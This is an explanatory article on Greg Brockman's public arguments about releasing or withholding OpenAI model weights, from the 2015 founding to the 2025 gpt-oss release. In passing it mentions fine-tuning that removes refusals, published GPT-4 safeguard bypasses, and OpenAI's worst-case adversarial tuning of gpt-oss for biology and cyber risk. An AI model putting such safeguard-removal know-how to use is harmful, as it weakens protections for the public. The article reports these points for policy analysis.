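# Greg Brockman on open and closed model weights at OpenAI

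## Brockman's role and the early case for openness, 2015 to 2018

Greg Brockman is a software engineer who co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2015. He is now its president and oversees most of its products. He studied at Harvard and MIT, dropped out in 2010 to join the online payments company Stripe, and was its first engineer, according to Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*. He later became Stripe's chief technology officer (CTO) and helped it grow from 4 to 250 employees, according to his website. He left in May 2015, taught himself machine learning from tutorials and books, and became OpenAI's CTO.

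OpenAI has followed three policies on releasing its work. At first it shared research and code by default. In 2019 it began to hold back its strongest models, and since August 2025 it has let anyone download some of its models while keeping the best ones to itself. Brockman has argued publicly for each policy. Sam Altman (now chief executive), Ilya Sutskever (the first research director) and Elon Musk (co-chair at the start) also explained the purpose of the "Open" in the company's name, but their explanations were not all the same.

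### What a developer releases when it releases a model

Almost every AI model today is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to improve the network's output on example data. This step accounts for much of the cost of building a model, and the resulting weights are saved as a file. OpenAI's first GPT language model, from 2018, has about 117 million weights, and the larger of its two gpt-oss models, from 2025, has about 117 billion.

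A model is closed if its developer keeps the file containing its weights on its own computers and lets other people's software send the model requests and receive answers through an API (application programming interface). If the developer instead puts the file online for anyone to download, run and modify, it is an open-weight model.

Open and closed models differ in who controls them. Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can log it, refuse it, charge for it, ban the sender or switch to a different model. Some companies let API customers adjust a model with their own data, but only on the company's computers and under its rules. Someone who has the weights needs no permission. With a big enough computer, they can run the model offline and unmonitored, study its internals, and keep using a version the developer would rather retire. They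 can also train it further on any data they like, including data that stops it from refusing dangerous requests.

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. It can delete its download page, but other people's copies will still work as well as the original. If someone discovers a harmful use a month after release, the developer of a closed model can try to block it the same day, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch. A company that withholds weights can still release them later.

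Open source, in the strict sense, requires releasing a model's weights, its code, and enough information about its training data for outsiders to rebuild the model. Weights alone are more like a compiled program. People can use and modify them but cannot easily work out how they were made. Many people, including Brockman, say "open source" when they mean open weights.

| Release | Date | What it is | Code to run it | Weights |
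|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | April 2016 | Test environments for learning programs | Yes | None: no trained model inside |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | Language model | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | Language model | Yes | Yes, smallest version first |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | Language model | No | No, access through an API |
| CLIP | January 2021 | Model that matches images with text | Yes | Yes, smaller versions first |
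| Whisper | September 2022 | Speech recognition model | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Language model that also accepts images | No | No, access through ChatGPT and an API |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Two language models | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI released the weights of CLIP and Whisper after it had put GPT-3 behind an API, so its history is not a simple move from open to closed. Its open-weight models from GPT-2 onward are also not open source in the strict sense, because OpenAI did not publish their training data.

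### The founding announcement

OpenAI started with a dinner that, according to Brockman, took place in August 2015 and included Musk, Altman, Sutskever and a handful of others. Brockman credits Musk and Altman with the vision of a project to build safe AI for humanity's benefit. He and Altman then began to recruit a team. On 11 December, he and Sutskever signed the announcement in which OpenAI (2015) introduced itself.

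They argued that AI might one day match people at virtually every intellectual task, that nobody could predict when, and that the possible damage was as hard to imagine as the benefit. When AI reached that level, they wrote, it would be important to have a leading lab that put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest. OpenAI, a non-profit with $1 billion in commitments and no shareholders to serve, might become that lab.

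The short passage on sharing said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. People tend to remember a broader commitment. Publication was encouraged but not required, and the list covered methods and the legal rights over them. Brockman and Sutskever made no promise about trained models or their weights. The omission probably meant little at the time, because a competent lab with the paper and the code could usually train its own copy of the model.

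The word "safely" has since disappeared from the announcement. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the text on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. Brockman and Sutskever wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) carried the same wording a day later. On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends at "as possible". The edit makes the founders look less cautious than they were, because it removes the safety condition they had placed on wide distribution from the first day.

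Altman and Musk were bolder in interviews at the launch. Altman said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, and Musk said that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) objected within a week. It argued that if AI surpasses human ability slowly, the world will probably have many AIs of roughly equal strength and time to adjust them. The main worry is then who controls them, and openness is a sensible answer. But progress might instead come as a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from feeble to superhuman. Sharing AI widely would then give the same system to careful and careless people before anyone has learned to control it.

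Brockman was more guarded about openness than Altman or Musk. In January 2016, in a Reddit Q&A with OpenAI's staff that Futurism excerpted, a reader asked what OpenAI would do if openness and safety came into tension. Brockman replied that only the mission was immutable: "Everything else is a tactic that helps us achieve that goal." He said the best results for the moment came from "being quite open", by which he meant publishing, open-sourcing code and helping universities and companies put AI to use. He could imagine exceptions, such as writing proprietary code for a company to secure an important collaboration, but he expected them to be very rare. He said OpenAI would be transparent about any change of approach unless disclosing it seemed unsafe, and would put safety first if openness and safety could not be reconciled.

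This is the most important thing Brockman said about openness in these years. It means later decisions to withhold a model do not by themselves contradict him. But it rules out very little, because OpenAI decides when openness has stopped being the best tactic. Outsiders can check only the promise to be transparent about changes. The same reader also asked how well OpenAI's culture would recognise signs of danger, the question the takeoff objection makes urgent, but Brockman did not address it.

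In the same session, Sutskever explained the "Open" in the name differently, writing that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI as much as possible. A company could pursue that aim without releasing a model. Wojciech Zaremba, another founding member, said OpenAI planned to do most of its research on public datasets. If it came to depend on a company's private data, it would push for an anonymised release or use less of that data.

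### Gym

The first big thing OpenAI gave away was OpenAI Gym, a research toolkit for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Brockman and John Schulman, a fellow founding member, launched it on 27 April 2016, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's $1bn non-profit launches 'gym' to train AI with Atari games* reported. In Gym, the program, called the agent, takes an action in an environment such as an Atari game or a simulated robot. The environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can before the episode ends.

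Gym supplied environments that all used the same commands. One command reset an environment to a starting state, and another carried out an action and returned the new observation, the reward and a flag marking whether the episode was over. A researcher who had written an agent for one task could therefore try it on many others with little extra work. At launch, Gym included 59 Atari games, along with board games, robot simulations and exercises such as adding long numbers.

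In the launch post, OpenAI named two problems Gym was meant to fix. Reinforcement learning had only small collections of tasks, often hard to set up, whereas image recognition had advanced with the help of ImageNet, a large shared set of labelled pictures for comparing methods. Researchers also described their tasks loosely, so two teams might report results on what looked like the same problem while using slightly different rewards or permitted actions, which can drastically change the difficulty. Gym gave each environment a version number, so that any change to CartPole-v0 would produce CartPole-v1 and nobody would compare scores across the two.

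Another argument for publishing code was that it lets other researchers judge whether a program has been tuned to do well on one task and nothing else. In most of machine learning, contest organisers can guard against this by hiding the test answers, but Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *OpenAI Gym* that reinforcement learning has no convenient equivalent. The team therefore asked contributors to the Gym website for a write-up detailed enough to let others reproduce the result, and said it wanted peer review rather than competition. It also wanted researchers to report how quickly an agent learned, since anyone with enough computers can get a better final score.

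It is a good argument for open code, but it has no bearing on whether the public should have a powerful trained system. Gym contained no trained model, so that question did not arise. Brockman and his colleagues did not even include a template for the agent, because they wanted users to build agents however they liked. They listed this among their design rules as "Environments, not agents". OpenAI had made the toolkit to speed up its own research and gave up no product by sharing it. Gym was also not fully open, since its robot tasks ran on MuJoCo, a proprietary physics simulator that offered free trial licences.

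### Basic research and products

Brockman made a broader case for openness in *Statement of Greg Brockman*, his written testimony for a Senate hearing on 30 November 2016, where he urged the country to "compete on applications, but cooperate on open, basic research". He argued that publishing let labs pool their discoveries and move faster, and that it attracted top scientists, most of whom cared more about improving the future than about money. He said it had also drawn the world's AI researchers to the United States, which could then shape the field's culture. Companies lost little by publishing, he argued, because whoever invents a technique usually has the staff and equipment to use it first.

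These reasons concern speed, recruitment and national advantage, and do not include Musk's, which was to spread control over AI. Brockman also noted, without complaint, that openness had a limit, since companies published their basic research "but not the details of their products". His example was DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, which had published its work on Atari games but not how it used the same techniques to run Google's data centres more efficiently. This distinction did not affect OpenAI in 2016, when it had nothing to sell. A large language model that customers will pay for is both a research result and a product, so it does not fit neatly into either category.

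By 2018 Brockman was also describing a growth in computing needs that made published code less useful to outsiders. He told a House hearing on 26 June that the computing power behind the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). OpenAI's new system for the video game Dota 2, which the company never released, had needed a cluster of around 10,000 machines, and he did not see how a university could get access to anything similar. He returned to the trend that September in a conference talk, *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI* (Brockman, 2018).

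Brockman concluded that academics needed some way to get computing power. The cost of training also made it important whether a company shared its weights, though he did not draw that conclusion. If outsiders cannot afford to repeat the training, a company can publish its papers and code, as the 2015 announcement encouraged, and still be the only one with a working model.

### The Charter

OpenAI's stated policy had started to change by then. On an early version of its mission page, OpenAI had said it would not keep information private for private benefit, but in the long term it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". This distinction between safety and private benefit was a usable test of whether secrecy was justified.

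In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of the principles it would follow on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company committed to providing public goods, which "today" included publishing most of its AI research. But it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. In that clause, OpenAI did not repeat the older pledge about private benefit, set a threshold for withholding research, or name a person or body to decide when a concern was serious enough.

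Brockman left the clause out when he summarised the Charter for the June hearing. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he focused on safety, cooperation between projects and the distribution of benefits, which he said should not be "locked up with any one entity". He had used nearly the same phrase in an interview for VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018). In the 2015 announcement, OpenAI had talked about distributing AI. Brockman now emphasised distributing its benefits, which a company can do through cheap services or shared profits while keeping the weights on its own machines. He had already told the Senate in 2016 that OpenAI wanted everyone to have the benefits, so the shift was not sudden.

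Brockman addressed publishing only when Representative Debbie Lesko asked what protected AI research from espionage and hacking. He answered that the field had grown out of a few academic labs whose ethos was to publish, so its core research circulated widely. Citing the Charter, he said that because more powerful systems were coming, developers had to start thinking about "things that should not be shared". He called this "a new muscle" and said that for now the decision was "kind of up to each company". He gave no example of a system too powerful to release. His written testimony did mention a language model that OpenAI had trained on an open dataset of books and had just released. This was GPT-1, whose weights had gone online that month.

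## The case for keeping weights closed, 2019 to 2023

Less than eight months after Brockman told Congress that developers would have to think about what not to share, OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2. It announced the model on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as GPT-1, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening passage for a page or more in prose that sometimes passed for human. But it also repeated itself, changed subject abruptly and described fires burning under water. Even on familiar topics, only about half of its attempts were reasonable.

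### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2. With it, OpenAI released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and text-generation code, but kept back the full model's weights, training data and training code. The company feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It also quoted its Charter, in which it had said it expected to publish less for safety reasons. Sutskever was one of the announcement's seven authors. Brockman gave feedback on a draft but was not an author.

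In February OpenAI had no public schedule for releasing the rest and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May, as MIT Technology Review noted, it revised its position and adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions of a model and pausing after each to study the effects.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | Also published |
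|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four sizes, a basic detection method |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Follow-up findings, a legal agreement for sharing models privately |
| November | 1.558 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

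During the pauses, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and shared the larger versions with selected outsiders. By August it had four research partners. Cornell University was testing whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute was examining whether extremists could exploit it. The University of Oregon was studying the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying whether software could detect its output. OpenAI also considered how soon others would build similar models. In May it judged that many groups could already train a model like the 355-million-parameter version, which made withholding it less useful.

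### A rehearsal for stronger models

Brockman gave his own reasons on Lex Fridman's podcast in April 2019, and they concerned GPT-2's successors more than GPT-2 itself. OpenAI had built the model largely by scaling up GPT-1, and it meant to scale up again by 10, 100 and 1,000 times without knowing what the results would be. He called GPT-1 a "good academic toy" whose benefits far outweighed its possible harms. A future "GPT-20" would be different, and a developer had to decide where between the two to stop releasing weights. He admitted that GPT-2 "could have gone either way".

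Brockman did describe some dangers. GPT-2 had learned from biased and offensive material on the internet, and people could use it to generate fake news or abuse on almost any topic. Some had already used the small version to fake statements by politicians. Brockman also thought that efforts to tell machine-written text from human text would eventually fail, and that readers might have to judge a message by who had sent it, which would make it somewhat harder to stay anonymous. If he was right, society could not rely on filtering out bad text, and controlling who could generate it would matter more.

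Brockman pointed out that some people found it obvious that OpenAI should have released GPT-2, while others found it obvious that it should not have. He took this disagreement as nearly proof that holding back was correct, because in unclear cases "you should probably default to caution". The argument is incomplete as it stands, because people disagree about many releases and their disagreement does not measure the likely harm.

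The argument is much stronger when combined with what he told the newsletter Tech Brew in December 2020: "There’s no undo button for open source" (*On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman*). If publishing and waiting look about equally good, a lab should wait, because only that choice is reversible and the lab may learn something in the meantime. But while the lab waits, researchers cannot study the model and the public cannot use it. With GPT-2 the wait lasted nine months.

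Brockman also wanted AI developers to practise deciding when to release models. He compared them to computer security researchers, who took years to work out what to do when they found a flaw in a company's software. They settled on responsible disclosure, which means telling the company privately and going public if it does not act within a set time. AI had no such custom, and Brockman said the response to GPT-2 proved it. The comparison is imperfect, because publishing a software flaw does little harm once the company has fixed it, but nobody can fix the public's susceptibility to fake news by a deadline. A lab that holds back a model therefore has no natural date for releasing it.

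At VentureBeat's Transform conference that year, Brockman said "You really need to have a dry run." He thought the worst case was a lab releasing a model with catastrophic effects and provoking a reactionary response. VentureBeat reported him saying that OpenAI wanted to develop "a norm for how you can not share". He said the argument that had "really tipped it" was that later models would be dual-use, meaning the same abilities would serve good and bad purposes.

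This part of his case holds even if GPT-2 was harmless, since the best time to rehearse is when mistakes do little harm. But OpenAI had told the public that it was withholding the model because of malicious uses, and many people judged the decision on that claim.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating what its models could do, and *Generation Text*, an article on GPT-3's first testers, gave GPT-2 as the example. They could also argue that secrecy would not protect anyone for long, because others could rebuild the model. Wired's *OpenAI's Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020) recounted how two recent master's graduates recreated GPT-2. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated it, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion weights.

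OpenAI had already answered this objection in February, when it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 but wrote that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications. It also said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", a much weaker position than "too dangerous to release", the phrase that both Wired and *Generation Text* used. The delay did give the field some time, but only because several other developers adopted staged release themselves and chose to wait. As of August, nobody had published a model of GPT-2's full size.

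The research partners found reasons for concern. In one Cornell test, 72% of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked the GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury team trained versions of the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Brockman's pessimism about detection also looked justified. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, and the company thought a usable one might need at least 99.9% accuracy. A detector that misclassified 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts.

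Cornell also scored the credibility of each size out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the version before it, OpenAI was more inclined to release it. Staged release worked as intended here, since the company measured the extra risk of each version against what was already public.

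When it released the full model in November, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The pauses may have helped, or GPT-2 may have written too badly to be worth misusing, so the lack of evidence does not settle who was right. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent.

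### Selling access to GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI began offering it through an API to a limited group of customers and did not publish the weights. Brockman co-signed the announcement with his colleagues Mira Murati and Peter Welinder. In it, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API:

- Revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
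- Models this large were so hard and expensive to run that few besides large companies could use the weights, whereas smaller businesses could use an API.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse, whereas with an open model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

The cost of running GPT-3 is a good reason to offer an API but not to withhold the weights, since OpenAI could have offered the API and also released the weights. Small businesses could then have rented the model from any company with enough computers, and competition between those companies might have lowered the price. It would probably also have lowered OpenAI's revenue, so this argument depends on the one about money.

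The argument about misuse rests on OpenAI's control over each request. A customer's software identifies itself with a secret key, and if OpenAI cancels the key, every application using it stops working. OpenAI can't cut off access to downloaded weights this way, because they run without a key.

On launch day, Brockman said that OpenAI would not sell the service for uses that broke its ethics code, such as generating spam or harassment (Vanian, 2020, *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*). OpenAI also reviewed each application before it went live, asking who would use it, how the developer would deal with misuse, and how freely users could generate text. An application that let anyone produce long passages on any subject was riskier than one with a length limit or a person checking the results.

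Brockman gave his fullest explanation in a podcast interview, Deloitte's *Ignite your AI curiosity with Greg Brockman*. He first cited revenue, "the simplest reason in some ways", but found the conflict within OpenAI more interesting. Its staff wanted everyone to benefit from AI but knew that a model general enough to be widely useful would also help bad actors. He rejected the idea that technologists could "toss it into the world" and leave others to deal with the consequences. Customers often started with a small quota, which OpenAI raised as they showed they could manage the risks. He compared this to the staged release of GPT-2, except that OpenAI was now expanding each customer's use of a model instead of publishing larger ones.

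Through the API, OpenAI can stop future requests but cannot recall text a customer has already generated, and it can act only on misuse it notices. It also decides what counts as misuse. The text adventure game AI Dungeon, an early API customer, had started out on GPT-2, which its makers could use without an application review.

Experience with the API supported the claim that nobody could predict all the harmful uses. After about two years, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. If it had released the weights, it might never have learned this, because it would not have seen users' requests. Outsiders could not see the requests sent to the API, so they largely had to trust OpenAI's report. The company also widened access, as it had said it would. By November 2021, tens of thousands of developers were using the API, and OpenAI offered them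 a free filter for harmful content, according to SiliconANGLE (2021).

### GPT-4 and the withheld details

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page technical report that omitted the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used to train it, the training method and how the company had put together the training data. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. This went well beyond keeping weights closed. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights either, but it had described how it built that model.

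Sutskever defended the decision in an interview with The Verge. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became able to cause great harm. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He predicted that within a few years everyone would see that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise". The headline of Vincent's article, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, identifies the speaker only as an "OpenAI co-founder". Brockman is also a co-founder, but the remarks are Sutskever's.

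Brockman was less blunt that spring. In TechCrunch's *Interview with OpenAI’s Greg Brockman* (2023), he declined to give specifics about GPT-4's training data and stressed the six months OpenAI had spent on safety training. He said that in internal tests GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for content that OpenAI's rules disallowed. Within hours of the launch, the security company Adversa AI published ways around the safeguards. Brockman did not deny the shortcomings, saying, "Getting it out in the world is how we learn". So far, only an app for visually impaired people could use GPT-4's image analysis. OpenAI would extend access slowly while it worked through issues such as facial recognition.

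In this approach, called iterative deployment, OpenAI deploys a series of models under its own control, watches what happens and adjusts the safeguards. In Axios' *Checking in with Open AI* (2023), Brockman contrasted it with developing a technology in isolation and then having to "deploy and hope" that the safety work was right. He presented OpenAI's large price cuts as part of the same plan, since cheaper access meant more users and more feedback. In his April 2023 TED talk, *The inside story of ChatGPT's astonishing potential*, he said that OpenAI had released ChatGPT partly so that people would become literate in AI, and that getting the technology right would "require participation from everyone". Chris Anderson, the head of TED, then asked him why there was not a huge risk of something terrible emerging. In the exchange, excerpted in The Hammock Papers (2025), Brockman called it a question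 of "degree and scale and timing" and said this was one reason to deploy incrementally.

In September 2026, Brockman described the period between GPT-4's training and launch in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, and OpenAI waited about six months to launch it. In the meantime, it released ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5, by his account to get its computer systems ready for GPT-4. The release also helped OpenAI learn how people would use the technology. In the same interview, he again declined to discuss the internal details of a new model, GPT-6 Astra.

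Critics of GPT-4's secrecy wanted a kind of participation that an API does not provide. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI argued that users need to know what data a model was trained on to judge where it will fail, just as they should not trust a self-driving car that has never trained in snow. William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had a commercial right to keep its secrets but asked how outside researchers could suggest fixes. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study the models and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for this purpose. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details but worried about the concentration of power and wanted independent bodies to help decide such questions. Others criticised OpenAI's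 name, and Walid Magdy of the Alan Turing Institute suggested "ClosedAI" instead, as Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*.

In 2019, Brockman told Fridman that a race to build AGI would put huge pressure on developers to drop safety, and that OpenAI would help a team that was further ahead if it shared the mission. In March 2023 he still warned that races could have bad side effects, but he told Axios that the likely net effect was "a race to the top on safety". Publishing methods could speed up the race, which is a safety argument for hiding them from competitors. Sutskever did not make this argument, and treated competition and safety as separate reasons for hiding methods.

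### The meeting with Macron

Brockman set out his views on regulation when he met the French president, Emmanuel Macron, in 2023. He compared AI with cryptography because both have good and bad uses. The Decoder explained the comparison in *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wants Frontier AI regulation*, noting that a model that translates languages and answers questions can also invent fake news.

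Cryptography is an awkward precedent for closed models, however. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for decades but lifted most of the restrictions around 2000, and the methods that now protect banking and messaging are public. Specialists trust these methods partly because so many people have tried to break them. Encryption is also mainly defensive, so distributing it widely protects far more people than it endangers. People disagree about whether the same is true of powerful AI models.

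Brockman proposed special oversight for the most capable models, known as frontier models, but said it should not come at the expense of other models, and especially the open-source community. This partly answered the charge that large AI companies wanted rules that would shut out smaller competitors. It also left more room for open models than Sutskever had in March, at least below the frontier.

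Brockman told Macron that OpenAI's most important safety decision had been iterative deployment, which he dated back to GPT-2. Iterative deployment and the staged release of GPT-2 both involved increasing exposure step by step. But OpenAI could no longer withdraw GPT-2 once the staged release ended with the full weights online, whereas it could still withdraw GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### Which reasons depend on capability

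Some of these reasons apply even to a model too weak to be dangerous. A company cannot take back weights once it has published them. It can learn from watching its customers, and it can charge more for a model that nobody else can supply. Trade secrets are worth keeping as long as competitors would benefit from them.

The argument from misuse applies only when a model would let people do serious harm that they could not easily do already. For other models, it hardly matters that the weights cannot be recalled after release. Defaulting to caution also makes sense only if the possible harm is large enough to justify keeping the benefits from everyone else. This is why Brockman could defend holding back GPT-2 while calling GPT-1 a toy, and why he could ask Macron to spare open-source developers.

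Brockman never said where the line was, and he described it in two ways that lead to different policies. On Fridman's podcast, he put it at some fixed level of ability between GPT-1 and "GPT-20". In his proposal to Macron, it moved with the frontier. GPT-3 was at the frontier in 2020 and well behind it by 2023, though its abilities had not changed. If the line moves with the frontier, the case for special treatment of GPT-3 had lapsed by 2023. With a fixed line, OpenAI would have to show that GPT-3 was still dangerous or rely on its commercial reasons for keeping the weights closed.

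## The case for releasing some weights, 2025 and 2026

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the first language model weights it had released since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI asked how dangerous the larger model could be in itself and how much it would add to what people could already download. The first question corresponds to Brockman's fixed line, and the second to his moving one.

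### The gpt-oss models

Both are text-only reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They use a design called mixture of experts. For each token, a word or piece of a word, every layer of the network uses only 4 of its blocks of weights, called experts. The larger model has 128 experts in each of its 36 layers, so it uses only a small share of its weights for each token.

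| Model | Weights | Used for each token | Memory needed | Closed OpenAI model of similar ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 80 GB (one data-centre chip) | o4-mini |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 16 GB (a good laptop) | o3-mini |

The comparisons come from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). o3-mini and o4-mini were two of OpenAI's smaller paid reasoning models. The computer must hold all the weights in memory, including those it is not using, so OpenAI compressed most of them to 4.25 bits each. At 16 bits each, a common format, the larger model would have taken about 234 GB.

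In 2020 OpenAI defended its API partly by arguing that few outsiders could run a model as large as GPT-3. That reason does not apply to a model that fits on a laptop. The licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone modify the models and sell services based on them without paying OpenAI. VentureBeat pointed out that Meta's licence for its Llama models was stricter, because services with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate paid licence.

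OpenAI described the training data only in outline, as trillions of tokens of mostly English text with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. The documentation explains how the models choose their experts, although Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reported that OpenAI had not disclosed this. A simple calculation gives each expert a score, and the model uses the four with the highest scores. OpenAI kept the methods behind its best models to itself. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said, as Goldman reported, that OpenAI had built gpt-oss only from publicly known components so that it could release a useful model without giving away trade secrets. Brockman had described a similar boundary to the Senate in 2016, when he said that companies published basic research but not product details.

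### "Complementary" to the paid models

On a video call with journalists the night before the release, Brockman acknowledged that "it's been a long time" since OpenAI's last open model and called the new ones "complementary to the other products that we release", Goldman reported. He said the open and paid models together would speed up OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

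A free model can draw customers away from a company's paid models or make those models more useful. gpt-oss nearly matches o4-mini, and VentureBeat expected it to take some business from OpenAI's paid models. But OpenAI said on the call that most of its API customers already combined its paid models with other developers' open ones, though it declined to give a figure. If one of those customers replaces a Chinese model with gpt-oss, OpenAI loses no sale, and it may gain one later because gpt-oss works with the same programming tools as its paid models.

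Brockman also said, in a story by Tong, that people can run open-weight models "behind their own firewall, on their own infrastructure." A hospital or ministry that may not send its data to an outside company cannot use OpenAI's API, but it can run an open model this way. Before the launch, OpenAI had worked with partners including AI Sweden and the telecoms company Orange on uses such as running the models on their own premises. The argument that open models complement the API is convincing for customers like these. It is weaker for a start-up with no such restrictions, which might use the free model instead of paying for the API.

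The argument that open models complement OpenAI's paid models works only while the paid models are better or do more. OpenAI told developers who wanted image handling or built-in tools to keep using its API. If it published the weights of its best model, any company with enough computers could sell the same product. The argument therefore justifies releasing some weights and keeping the best ones private. This is a commercial rule, and a company could follow it without considering safety.

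Altman gave a different reason. In a statement quoted by Axios, he said he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". Early in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open model, Altman, not Brockman, also said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about such models.

OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) made the national argument at greater length. It argued that the country with the most popular models sets the standards others follow, and that good American open models would encourage undecided countries to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI". It also quoted OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, which called the choice between open and closed models "a false choice" and said the two could work "in a complementary way". The submission used "complementary",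 Brockman's key word, months before the press call.

Brockman discussed gpt-oss again in mid-August on the Latent Space podcast, in an episode titled *Greg Brockman on OpenAI's Road to AGI*. Summify's machine-written summary of the episode lists an "American tech stack" that depends on OpenAI's models as one of the release's aims, and describes that dependence as good for business. The summary does not separate Brockman's words from his hosts', so it is only weak evidence that he shared Altman's argument. If he did, it would help explain how a free model could serve both OpenAI's interests and the country's.

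### Testing the worst case

OpenAI still had to answer its 2020 argument that it could not respond to misuse of an open model. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that this also applied to gpt-oss, so OpenAI had to estimate the possible harm before release.

As a precaution, OpenAI removed some harmful material from the training data, especially hazardous biological knowledge, with filters it had used for an earlier model, GPT-4o. Training a model to refuse a question leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights, where an attacker may be able to extract it. A model trained without the material contains less of that knowledge, although an attacker can still try to add it through further training.

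To simulate an attacker, OpenAI then tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b for harmful use in biology and cybersecurity. It compared their abilities with the "High" risk threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, and neither version reached it. OpenAI published the work in a separate paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Three outside groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations. VentureBeat reported that on biology tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation, the tuned model performed close to o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below the threshold.

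The second question was whether gpt-oss would make open models as a group much more dangerous in biology. OpenAI concluded that it would not. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model without special tuning came close to the harmful version of gpt-oss-120b.

The threshold result is the better reason for release, because it would hold even if no other developer had published anything. It also addresses the right danger, since testing only the version of a model trained to refuse harmful requests would reveal little about what people could do with its weights. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the main tests and made the decision. It also used 2025 training techniques, and the weights will still be available when attackers have better techniques.

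The comparison with other open models is less reassuring when used as a general rule. If each developer publishes a model slightly more capable than the best one available, no single release adds much danger, but the total increase after ten releases may be large.

The release also had a safety benefit. OpenAI had not trained the models to make their written reasoning look acceptable, because it believed this could hide signs of misbehaviour. Outside researchers could now study that reasoning on their own computers, and OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems. This partly answered critics of GPT-4 who had asked how outsiders could help fix a model they could not examine, but the release did not show what was in the training data, which some critics had also wanted to know.

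### A model that others soon passed

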